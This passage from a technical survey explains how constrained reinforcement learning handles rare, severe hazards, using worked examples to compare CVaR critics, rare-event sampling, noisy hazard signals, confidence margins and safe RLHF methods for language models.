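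In three simulated tasks, with 30 runs each and a permitted violation rate of 2%, Canary's average violation rates were 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%. It stayed within the limit in every run of the first task and in 26 runs of each of the others. In two of the tasks, every run settled on a policy that failed Cantelli's condition, yet most of these policies met the 2% limit. The safety margin therefore came from the looseness of the bound, and it reduced the reward. In a navigation task, a CVaR-based method stayed within the limit just as often and earned a reward of 6.4, compared with Canary's 4.0.

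### Critics that predict a bell curve

A learner that limits the CVaR needs a critic that predicts more than the mean. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained one to predict the variance as well. They could train it much like an ordinary critic, because the variance of the remaining total equals the variance that arises in the current step plus the discounted variance from the next state onwards. If the total follows a normal distribution, its mean and variance determine the CVaR.

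Tang and colleagues applied this method, WCPG, to the returns of a simulated car that had to turn across traffic or merge. The policy took α as an input, and with a smaller α it waited for wider gaps and collided less. They had first tried raising the collision penalty from 50 to as much as 1,000, but the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, carries the idea over to a separate cost with its own budget. The version that Tetteh and Fleming used as a baseline estimates the tail as

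CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor that multiplies σ is about 1.755 for α = 0.1 and 2.063 for α = 0.05. According to the summary in *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, WCSAC requires this estimate to be at most d for every state and action. The policy maximises reward minus a safety weight times the estimate, and training adjusts the weight automatically, like a Lagrange multiplier. Taken literally, a limit on every action is stricter than a limit on the policy as a whole. The short path has a CVaR of 20 whenever the agent chooses it, so even one trip in 48 would break the limit.

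The Gaussian formula for CVaR can be far off for a probabilistic hazard, whose outcomes don't follow a bell curve. For the five hazards with a mean of 1, the formula with α = 0.05 gives CVaRs of 3.1, 7.2, 10.0, 21.5 and 66.2, while the true values are 2, 10, 20, 20 and 20. The estimate is half the true value when p equals α and more than three times the true value for the rarest hazard. On the short path at p = 0.15, the formula gives about 18, which is close enough to the true value of 20 to rule the path out.

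Tangri and Calliess measured a far larger error in the probability of exceeding the budget. In one of their tasks, a Gaussian with the measured mean and variance predicted violations in roughly one episode in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. In another, the Gaussian predicted roughly one in ten million, and the actual rate was about thirty thousand times higher.

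### The car and the speeding fine

Armengol Urpí and colleagues compared three algorithms on the car that risks a fine of 25, with probability 0.2, at every step above the speed limit. The critic in RAAC, which is their O-RAAC algorithm without the component for recorded data, learned the whole distribution of returns, while the critic in WCPG assumed that the distribution was Gaussian. Both algorithms tried to maximise the average return of the worst 10% of episodes, while D4PG maximised the overall average. In this table, higher returns are better.

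| Algorithm | CVaR of the return, worst 10% | Mean return | Steps above the speed limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

RAAC stayed below the speed limit. Compared with the learner that ignored risk, its average return was 31.8 points lower and its worst-case average was 32.2 points higher. WCPG behaved like the learner that ignored risk. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to WCPG's Gaussian assumption, which they say led it to underestimate the variance of the return from driving fast and so overestimate the CVaR.

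The shape of the distribution is probably not the main reason. Thirteen independent chances of a fine give a standard deviation of about 36, and a Gaussian with that spread and a mean of 79.8 has a CVaR of about 16.5. This is close to the measured 15.8 and far below RAAC's 48.0, so an agent using a Gaussian critic with an accurate variance would have driven slowly.

The published formula for WCPG may be a better explanation. It multiplies the standard deviation by φ(α)/Φ(α), about 0.74 at α = 0.1, instead of 1.755. With that factor, the fast policy would appear to have a CVaR of about 53, better than 48. It is unclear from the paper on the car whether its code used the published formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence that underestimating the tail can make a risk-averse learner reckless, but weaker evidence that a Gaussian critic must make it reckless.

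### Critics that predict quantiles

RAAC's critic learns the *quantile function*. For each level τ between 0 and 1, this function gives the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. The method also works for costs, where the dangerous outcomes are in the upper tail.

The critic learns by *quantile regression*. For each unit of error in its prediction for level τ, the loss is τ if the prediction is too low and 1 − τ if it is too high. On the short path at p = 0.15, raising a prediction between 2 and 20 by one unit adds 1 − τ to the loss in the 85% of episodes without a guard and subtracts τ in the other 15%, so the average loss changes by 0.85 − τ. Predictions for levels below 0.85 therefore fall to 2 and those for levels above 0.85 rise to 20, which is the correct distribution.

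In practice, the loss is usually quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This makes it less sensitive to outliers, as Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*. The algorithm computes the targets with the same kind of update as an ordinary cost critic, except that it draws the level of the next state's prediction at random.

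The CVaR is then the average of the predictions for levels between 1 − α and 1. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.15, all of these predictions are 20. With p = 0.01, the predictions are 2 for levels from 0.95 to 0.99 and 20 for levels above 0.99, so the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. This is just over the budget, because p is just over the threshold of 0.83%.

The Lagrangian method needs two changes to use this number. The policy update subtracts λ times the CVaR instead of λ times the mean cost, and the multiplier update becomes

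λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR − d)).

On the short path at p = 0.15, the mean is 0.3 below the budget, so the ordinary update lowers λ. The CVaR is 15 above the budget, so the new update raises λ steeply. Whether the agent then finds the long path depends on exploration.

The CVaR in this update can come from the critic or from completed episodes. A later version of WCSAC (2023) replaced the Gaussian with quantiles but still used the critic's estimate. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) object in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, uses the critic's CVaR to update the policy but sets λ from the costliest fraction of recent episodes. It also adds random noise to the training of several reward critics to keep them from converging on the same poor solution.

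The error in the critic's CVaR is provably at most the root-mean-square error of its quantiles divided by √α. This bound is looser for smaller tails, allowing a CVaR error of up to 4.5 times the quantile error at α = 0.05 and up to 10 times at α = 0.01.

SL-SAC had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In tests with different tail sizes, focusing on the worst 20% of episodes lowered costs with little loss of reward. These results are average costs, so they don't directly show how much the tail improved. In a driving simulator with random traffic, neither SL-SAC nor any of the methods compared with it met the strict cost limit of 0.1.

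### The worst steps instead of the worst episodes

The CVaR also has a formula that requires neither sorting episodes nor learning quantiles:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }.

Here t is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess over it, divided by α. On the short path at p = 0.15 and α = 0.05, t = 2 gives 2 + 0.15 × 18/0.05 = 56, and t = 20 gives 20, so the minimum is 20. At p = 0.01, t = 2 gives the minimum, 5.6.

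Replacing the excess with another function of C − t gives other measures of risk. Economists call this family *optimised certainty equivalents*. It includes the mean-variance criterion and entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes (*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, 2026).

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) build a constrained learner that applies this formula to the cost of each step instead of the total cost of an episode. With t fixed, each step has a modified cost of t + max(c − t, 0)/α, so the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP. A standard algorithm such as PPO can handle it, while an outer loop adjusts t and λ. They prove that the Lagrangian version has the same solution as the original problem if,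 for every t in some range around the best one, at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. They say that earlier work on limiting the CVaR of whole episodes had no comparable result.

Limiting the cost of the worst steps instead of the worst episodes matters when a hazard persists. In the ten-step zone with p = 0.1 and L = 1, 10% of steps have a cost of 1 whether the hazard activates per step or per episode, so the worst 10% of steps average 1 in both cases. But the CVaR of the episode's total cost was about 2.85 with per-step activation and 10 with per-episode activation. A limit on the worst steps doesn't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't depend on whether the costly steps all fall in the same episode.

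In tests on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the method had an average cost of zero over the last ten episodes, while unconstrained PPO averaged between 38 and 207. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button task and from 21.9 to 13.6 in the goal task, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the pushing task. Ten episodes without cost are weak evidence about rare, costly episodes, since a policy that incurs a cost in one episode in five would still have a run of ten without any about 11% of the time. Lee and colleagues added randomness only as slight noise in the agent's actions, so entering a hazard always had a cost.

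### Comparing costs with a safe pattern

*SteinGate* measures how far the costs of recent episodes depart from a reference distribution of acceptable costs, which the designer specifies. This avoids estimating the tail. The algorithm first divides each episode's total cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. On the short path of the Guarded Maze, a crossing without a guard then counts as 0.4 and one with a guard as 1.

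Costs treated this way often pile up at 0, where nothing went wrong, and at 1, where the episode used up or exceeded the budget. A smooth curve fits such data badly, so the reference includes a separate probability for each value. The measure of departure increases if too many episodes are at 1 or too few are at 0. Between 0 and 1, it compares the shapes of the distributions using a *Stein discrepancy*, which can be computed from just the sampled costs and the slope of the logarithm of the reference density.

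The algorithm multiplies this measure by a weight and adds it to the risk of the reference. If the sum is below a threshold, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost. This switch replaces the Lagrange multiplier, so a large reward can't outweigh the safety limit.

In a navigation task with a point robot, 98.7% of episodes late in training stayed within the budget, and their average return was 9.8. An earlier method based on extreme value theory, which models the tail directly, was equally safe but averaged only 3.7. Constrained policy optimisation averaged 19.2 in the episodes that stayed within the budget, but only 26% did.

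The cut-off at 1 makes the method insensitive to severity. A guard who brings the total to 6 has the same effect as one who brings it to 20, so SteinGate behaves more like a chance constraint than a CVaR limit. The paper argues that once an episode exceeds the budget, the violation itself matters more than its size. A poor reference can also stop progress. Every path in the Guarded Maze incurs some cost, so a reference that expects many zero-cost episodes could keep the algorithm in its cost-reducing mode indefinitely. The paper treats a run that stays in this mode as a sign that the reference may be too strict.

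### Penalising disagreement between critics

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, also address the problem that a limit on mean cost can miss rare, high-cost episodes. They train five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions on which the critics disagree. They set the size of the penalty with a formula that Louis Bachelier devised in 1900 to price options, which here reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

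This penalty addresses a lack of knowledge about the cost, whereas the CVaR addresses random variation in it. Each critic predicts a mean cost, so after enough crossings of the short path at p = 0.15, all five should predict about 4.7. The penalty then almost disappears, although 15% of crossings still cost 20. Hou and colleagues state that their method doesn't control random hazards that the data cover well. The method also multiplies the penalty by λ, which depends on the mean cost. On the short path, λ would tend to fall to zero, and the penalty would then have no effect even if the critics still disagreed.

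The experiments compared seven methods on five tasks, with five runs for each combination. In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy met the limit on mean cost, but its CVaR exceeded the same limit. Each policy was tested on 20 episodes, so CVaR with a 5% tail is the cost of the single highest-cost episode. No competing method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task, but the confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only 3 of the 30 comparisons.

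It is also unclear how much the disagreement penalty contributed to this. In the task with a four-legged robot, the penalty was almost never active, since λ was above zero in only 0.1% of logged updates. The high costs came from the agent reaching unusual states, not from a hidden random draw, so the tasks are a better test of unfamiliar dangers than of probabilistic hazards. Hou and colleagues propose combining the penalty with a distributional cost critic and a separate constraint that stays active when λ is zero.

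## Learning a risk that is rarely seen or wrongly reported

Enforcing a safety limit requires an estimate of the risk, which the learner usually has to make from its own experience. The hazard may be too rare to appear in that experience, the signal that reports it may be wrong, or the hazard's probability may drift during training. More data helps when the hazard is rare, but it doesn't correct a wrong signal, and old data can make the estimate worse when the probability drifts.

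### How many visits a rare hazard takes

If a hazard zone activates with probability 0.01 per visit, an agent that visits it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no activation. A single activation is enough to prove that the zone can do harm, but clean visits, however many there are, can only put an upper bound on the activation probability p. After n clean visits, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n, or 3% after 100 visits.

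In the Guarded Maze, the CVaR limit with α = 0.05 allowed the agent to always take the short path only if p, the probability that the guard is active, was at most 0.83%. To be 95% confident that p is this low, an agent would need about 360 crossings without a guard. Each crossing must be in a separate episode, because when activation is drawn once per episode, ten steps in the zone give only one sample.

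Measuring p takes much longer than bounding it. After n visits, the standard error of the observed frequency, relative to p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For a relative error of 10% at p = 0.01, the agent needs 0.99/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 visits, about 99 of which would include an activation. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% takes ten billion simulations.

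An agent that doesn't know how its actions change the state has to learn that too. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, prove that the following number of samples is enough to bring the reward within ε of the best possible and every cost within ε of its limit, with probability 1 − δ:

(256/ε²) × S²AH³ × log(12(N + 2)SAH/δ).

Here S, A and N are the numbers of states, actions and constraints, and H is the episode length. Halving ε quadruples the requirement, but adding constraints raises it only a little. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to a hundred raises it by about 30%. Rare hazards increase the requirement because they call for a small ε. If each activation has a cost of 1 and p is 0.01, an ε of 0.01 is as large as the expected cost of a visit.

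### What rarity does to the multiplier and the critic

If a guard is on the short path in 1% of episodes and demands 400 on top of the fixed cost of 2, the mean cost is 6, which is over the budget of 5. A batch of 20 crossings has an 82% chance of including no guard. The measured mean is then 2, so the Lagrange multiplier falls even though the policy is over budget. If the batch includes one guard, the measured mean is 22 and the multiplier jumps. The multiplier rises on average, as it should, but its updates are noisy because the standard deviation of the batch mean is about 8.9, while the true mean is only 1 over budget.

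Noise can also raise the multiplier when the policy is within the limit, as on the short path at p = 0.15. Clean batches can't offset this increase in advance, because the multiplier can't go below zero.

A cost critic has a similar problem. If a hazard has p = 0.01 and L = 100, the mean cost of a visit is 1. If the critic moves its forecast 10% of the way towards each observed cost, an activation raises the forecast by about 10. Each clean visit then lowers it by 10%, so it falls below 1 after 22 clean visits. In the long run the forecast is too low about 80% of the time and far too high for most of the rest. A smaller learning rate would reduce these swings, but the critic would adapt more slowly when the policy changes.

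*Safety Modulation* (2025) trains its cost critic with an extra term that discourages large forecasts of future risk, to prevent overestimates. This may be the wrong correction for a rare hazard, since the forecast is usually too low already.

### Simulating the hazard more often

In a simulator, the designer can use *importance sampling*, which makes a rare hazard more common and then reweights the results to correct for the change. If the real probability is 0.01 and the simulator activates the hazard on half of all visits, each activation gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each clean visit a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If each activation has cost L, 100 simulated visits with about 50 activations give an estimated mean cost of about 50 × 0.02 × L/100 = 0.01L, which matches the true mean. The relative error is about 10% after these 100 visits, whereas sampling at the real probability would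 take about 9,900 visits to reach the same error.

*FIRE* (2022) builds these weights into Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The task is to decide where a network operator should run and back up its services, given that rare failures may occur. Failures occur far more often in training than in reality, and the weights keep them from having too much influence on the learned values.

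Importance sampling requires the designer to control the hazard, which rules out most training in the real world. The simulated hazard must be possible wherever the real one is. The designer must also know the true probability, because it is part of the weight. If p is really 0.02, weights based on 0.01 halve the estimated cost, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. The method can therefore teach the agent what happens when the crane works, such as how severe the harm is and whether a quick reaction reduces it, but not how often the crane works.

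Long episodes add a further difficulty because the weights of successive steps multiply. In a ten-step crossing with a simulated activation rate of 50% per step, the weight is about 930 if the hazard never activates and about one ten-millionth if it activates five times. Five activations are typical at that rate, while only one crossing in 1,024 has none, so a few crossings dominate the estimate. Lowering the simulated rate to 10% reduces the weight of a crossing with no activations to 2.6. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* instead smooths the weights while its sampler is learning, so that no crossing has almost zero influence.

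The best simulated rate may also vary from state to state. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) learn it with methods that resemble reinforcement learning, to estimate how often a given policy fails. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) also treats the failure probability as a value to learn, and alters the simulator's transitions so that failures occur more often. Both evaluate an existing policy, whereas Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR algorithm applies importance sampling during training by choosing harder episodes for the learner.

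### False alarms and misses

Often the agent doesn't observe harm directly but relies on a detector. Take an alarm that misses 10% of activations and goes off on 5% of visits when the hazard is inactive. With p = 0.01, it sounds on

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%

of visits, nearly six times the true rate. Only about 15% of these alarms are genuine. An agent that records a cost of L at every alarm will greatly overestimate the danger of the zone.

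If the alarm is instead equally unreliable everywhere, the recorded rate is 5.85% inside the zone and 5% outside, which makes the zone look slightly less dangerous relative to the area outside than it really is. False alarms also use up the budget wherever the agent goes. With a cost of 1 per alarm, 100 completely safe steps have an expected recorded cost of 5.

If the designer knows the false-alarm rate a and the miss rate m, the true probability follows from the alarm rate f:

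p = (f − a)/(1 − a − m).

Here this gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes related corrections for rewards. One of them handles several reward levels, using a table of how often each true value produces each reported one. The paper treats an image-based judge of whether an agent has completed a computer task as a noisy signal of this kind.

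When the hazard is rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the designer assumes a rate of 5% and it is really 6%, the estimate of p more than doubles, to 2.2%. If it is really 4%, the estimate is negative. An error in the miss rate matters much less. If the true miss rate is 20% instead of the assumed 10%, the estimate is still 0.88%. If neither rate is known, an alarm rate of 5.85% is equally consistent with a perfect alarm at p = 5.85% and with no hazard at all, where every alarm is false. Even when both rates are known exactly, the agent now needs about 76,000 visits to estimate p with a 10% relative error, because it has to detect 85 extra alarms per 10,000 visits among 500 false ones.

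*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of reward noise. The alarm gives no information about the hazard when a + m = 1, where the denominator is zero, because it then sounds equally often whether or not the hazard is active.

Whether missed or false reports of a hazard do more damage depends on how the agent uses the signal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a supervisor interrupts the agent, which ends the episode and gives a reward of −1. Missing a fraction m of interventions only weakens this signal, as if the penalty were −(1 − m), and the algorithm was very robust to such misses. False interventions also prevent the agent from seeing what would have happened later in the episode. At a rate of 1% per step, they cut short 63% of 100-step episodes.

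Missed hazards are a bigger problem for a learner with a cost budget, because it has to know how high the cost is and not only which actions to avoid. If the agent fails to record 10% of the guards in the Guarded Maze, the short path appears to meet the mean limit for p up to 18.5%, instead of 16.7%. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) requires that learned labels never mark an unsafe state as safe, but allows them to mark safe states as unsafe. Its environment is deterministic. With a random hazard, meeting this requirement would mean marking the whole zone as unsafe, however small p is.

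False alarms can also be harmless when a real danger produces a warning every time, because the agent can learn to discount inconsistent warnings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested a language-model agent that received only a warning or no warning at each step and reflected on its experience between episodes. In two of five simple grid tasks, false-alarm rates of up to 50% had no effect on the final result. In one of them, the danger was a particular button, so the agent could easily discount warnings elsewhere. In a task where the agent had to avoid pushing boxes irreversibly, the score fell from 43 to 35 once the false-alarm rate reached 10%. An agent that discounts inconsistent warnings would also discount a genuine hazard that is active on one visit in a hundred.

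### Adding a margin

A pessimistic learner allows for its ignorance by requiring

estimated cost + confidence width ≤ d.

The width shrinks as data accumulate. Like Hou and colleagues' penalty for disagreement between critics, it accounts only for uncertainty about the mean and doesn't limit how bad the worst trips can be.

For that path, the 95% width after n crossings is about 1.645 × 6.43/√n. Suppose the measured mean is exactly 4.7, the agent knows the long path has a cost of 4, and the short path earns 8 more reward. The agent can mix the two paths so that the pessimistic mean is at most 5.

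| Crossings observed | Width | Share of trips on the short path | Reward lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.11 | 36% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 57% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 97% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 100% | 0 |

The true best policy takes the short path every time, so the whole loss in the last column comes from not knowing the path's mean cost. The loss is high here because that mean is only 0.3 below the budget. A path with a mean cost of 3 and the same spread would pass after 28 crossings.

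*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses this margin to train language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, divides the data in two. It uses the first part to train a model whose average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation stays within the limit. It inflates this margin because repeated checks on the same data make a model look safer than it is. It then uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the average cost, and returns the model only if that bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model. The paper proves that the chance of returning a model whose average cost is over the limit is at most a chosen δ.

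The proof relies on the sample mean being roughly normal, which is reasonable for large samples of ordinary costs but not for rare, severe ones. The guard in the earlier example demands 400 in 1% of episodes, so in 37% of samples of 100 crossings, every crossing costs 2. The measured standard deviation and the width are then both zero, and the path passes a 95% test with an upper bound of 2, although its true mean cost is 6. The method would wrongly approve the path at least 37% of the time instead of at most 5%.

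HC-RLHF can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but does need the largest possible cost. The resulting bound is safe but wide. For a probability estimated from 1,000 clean visits, the Hoeffding width used by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues is 0.047 at 95% confidence. They combine it with a Bernstein width, which accounts for the low observed variance and is only 0.0029, close to the 3/n rule. The Bernstein width stays above zero after a clean record because its second term depends only on n.

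### When the limit is random or the risk drifts

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, apply the same pessimism to a limit that is itself random and unknown, such as the safe speed on an unfamiliar road in changing weather. Their constraint requires a safety score to meet a threshold, so a pessimistic learner raises the threshold. If the constraint were a cost budget instead, the learner would lower the budget.

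Their algorithm, SPOT, observes a sample of the threshold at every step. It estimates the mean for each state, action and step from a *growing window*, the most recent fraction γ of all episodes. After N visits within the window, the confidence width is

√(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ)/N),

capped at H, where m is the number of constraints and T the number of episodes. SPOT adds this width to the estimate in its pessimistic mode and subtracts it in its optimistic mode. The Lagrangian method then uses the result as its limit.

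In either mode, the total reward lost relative to the best policy and the total violation grow at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Running four times as many episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound on total violation but halves the bound on average violation per episode. The pessimistic mode reduces violation but loses more reward, and a setting between 0 and 1 blends the two modes.

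These bounds are weaker in practice than they sound. With one constraint, ten states, two actions, ten steps and 10,000 episodes, the width doesn't fall below its cap of 10 until a state-action pair has been visited about 70 times, and it reaches 1 only after about 7,000 visits. The total violation also sums signed differences, so episodes above the threshold offset those below it. SPOT compares the expected score with the expected threshold. If the budget in the Guarded Maze were 2 on half of all days and 8 on the rest, the long path's cost of 4 would be within the average budget of 5 but exceed the actual budget on half of the days. Zuo and He give proofs but no experiments.

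A longer window gives a more accurate estimate but adapts more slowly when the risk changes. Suppose a hazard is visited once per episode and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03 at episode 10,000. With γ = 0.5, the window still contains old data until episode 20,000, when an average over the full history would have reached only 0.02. A fixed window of 1,000 episodes would contain only new data after 1,000 episodes, but with about 30 activations its relative error would never fall below about 18%. Even a short window can't detect the rise until enough activations have occurred to reveal it. Zuo and He describe thresholds that change over time, but their accuracy guarantee is for an estimate of a fixed mean.

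### Staying within the limit from the first episode

A square-root bound permits violations early in training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for agents with several goals. With high probability, every policy its algorithm executes stays within the limit, and the gap to the best safe policy still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The algorithm combines optimistic estimates of reward, which encourage exploration, with pessimistic bounds on cost.

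For this, the learner must already know a policy that is strictly within the limit, and the cost of that policy. In the Guarded Maze, the long path is such a policy, with an expected cost 1 unit below the limit. If all the agent knows about the short path is that it never costs more than 20, it can take that path on one trip in sixteen and stay within the limit on mean cost even if the guard is always there. What it learns on those trips lowers its upper bound on the short path's expected cost, so it can take that path more often. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can first estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid any violation. If it knows neither, the total violation is bounded by a constant that doesn't grow with T. In all these results, "violation" refers to expected cost, so a single trip may still cost 20.

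The learner may also train in a simulator that has the wrong probability for the hazard. A confidence width doesn't cover this error, because more simulated data shrinks the width around the wrong value. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the limit to hold for the worst model within a designer-chosen distance of the simulator. If a simulated probability of 0.01 could be as high as 0.02 within that distance, the agent has to plan for 0.02. A larger distance reduces the reward the agent can get.

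One approach limits the highest cost at any step instead of the total cost. With this constraint, even a two-state problem can have a gap between the best policy and the one the Lagrangian method finds. The approach therefore minimises either the excess over the limit or the negative reward divided by a large number β, whichever is larger. Reducing any excess then takes priority over reward until the excess is very small. With a discount factor of 0.99, β = 1,000 guarantees an excess of at most 0.1. In tests, including one with a pole balanced on a cart, the approach kept to its limits when the physics differed from training.

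For a probabilistic hazard, however, the paper's measure averages over possible next states before taking the maximum, so it is not really a peak. If the next step has a cost of 100 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, the undiscounted value is 1, the same as the mean. The paper notes that the measure is equivalent to the true peak only in the deterministic case.

### Costs learned from human judgements

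Sometimes people can recognise unsafe behaviour but cannot write down a cost for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) uses a single label, safe or unsafe, for a whole stretch of behaviour. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, gives each step a probability of being safe, and these probabilities are multiplied to give the probability that the whole stretch is safe. Ten steps at 0.99, for example, give about 0.90. By training on the labels, the network learns which steps make a stretch unsafe. The constraint then requires the average of these products, which is the predicted share of safe episodes, to be above a chosen level.

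This method suits probabilistic hazards fairly well. If identical crossings are safe 99 times and unsafe once, the one unsafe label is correct, and a network trained on a representative sample will predict a safety probability of about 0.99. The policy also receives the network's memory, which could help it react to a persistent hazard. In Low and Kumar's tests, a policy without this memory couldn't fully meet the constraint.

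Labels don't convey severity, and comparisons convey little of it when one option is clearly worse. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that a person prefers behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 with probability σ(C₂ − C₁), where C is the cost and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When behaviour 2 costs 5 more, this probability is already 99.3%. If the person always prefers behaviour 1, raising the estimated difference from 5 to 500 barely improves the fit, so training does little to increase it. Someone who always prefers the long path to meeting the guard gives the same answers whether the guard demands 18 or 18,000.

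*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that the model therefore tends to learn a symmetrical distribution of costs when the real one has a long upper tail. The estimated mean is then too low, so the agent may exceed the limit even when its estimated cost is within it. The paper proposes a *dead zone*, in which training pushes the cost of unsafe behaviour above a positive number instead of just above zero. It proves that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail, and reports better safety and reward than earlier methods. The proof doesn't show that the tail is the right size, because that depends on a number chosen by the designer and not on how bad the harm was.

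Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, avoid using a cost model because, they argue, its errors accumulate over long tasks. People judge which of two recorded movements performs the task better and separately label each as safe or unsafe. Training makes safe movements more likely and unsafe ones less likely, with a multiplier to balance this against the comparisons. The weights on safe and unsafe examples adjust for how many there are of each, so a few unsafe examples can have as much influence as many safe ones. This keeps rare harm from having too little effect on training, but it also discards the information about how rare the harm is. If the two groups have equal influence, a hazard at p = 0.001 could deter the agent almost as much as one at p = 0.1.

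### Language models with a learned cost

Training a language model on human preferences is a short version of the same problem, in which each response is an episode. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used the Lagrangian method to maximise the first while limiting the second. The harm score was positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. They first required every response to score at most zero, which is an almost-sure constraint. Because this was hard to guarantee, they limited the mean score instead, which allows nine safe responses scoring −2 to offset one unsafe response scoring +18. The labels were also noisy, as annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time.

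Another weakness of HC-RLHF is that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train its cost model only on comparisons, whereas Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero point of the score. Adding 10 to every cost leaves all comparisons unchanged, so the data don't determine what a limit of zero means. The statistical guarantee covers errors in the average learned cost, but not errors in the learned cost itself.

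Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, avoid the zero-point problem by comparing the new model with a reference model, which cancels out any constant. Their method, RAD, lines up the two models' cost distributions from lowest to highest and requires the new model's to be lower by a set amount. The designer can weight every part of the distribution equally or, as with CVaR, count only the highest costs.

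On a test set of prompts, 97% of responses from the CVaR version were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF, but its mean cost was higher and its responses were usually less helpful. The cost model used in training also judged these responses, so its errors could also have affected these results. With an independent judge and harder prompts, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. The win rate varied by 7.8 points between training runs, so the comparison is weak evidence of an advantage.

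RAD's constraint can also miss rare harm because it adds up improvements without subtracting deterioration. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 10, while a new model's responses have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. The constraint counts an improvement of 9.9, although the new model's mean cost is also 10 and its tail is far worse. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no part of the distribution gets worse. The paper reports that this condition is typically almost met by the end of training.

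Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the tail size α as an input, so a user can choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. For each prompt, the method maximises the average score of the worst fraction α of responses, after a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It has no separate cost limit, and it averages these tail scores over all prompts, so good results on most prompts can offset very harmful responses to a few. The single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each α, and setting α through the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

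## How caution can stop a learner from finding the safe route

A risk-averse agent may never discover a safe route, because it has to try a route to learn that it is safe, and caution makes it try fewer unfamiliar ones. Some training methods also discard the trips that went well. In the constrained Guarded Maze, for example, some agents with a CVaR limit end up taking neither path and never reach the goal, although the long path would get them there at a cost of 4, within the budget of 5.

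### The hot stove effect

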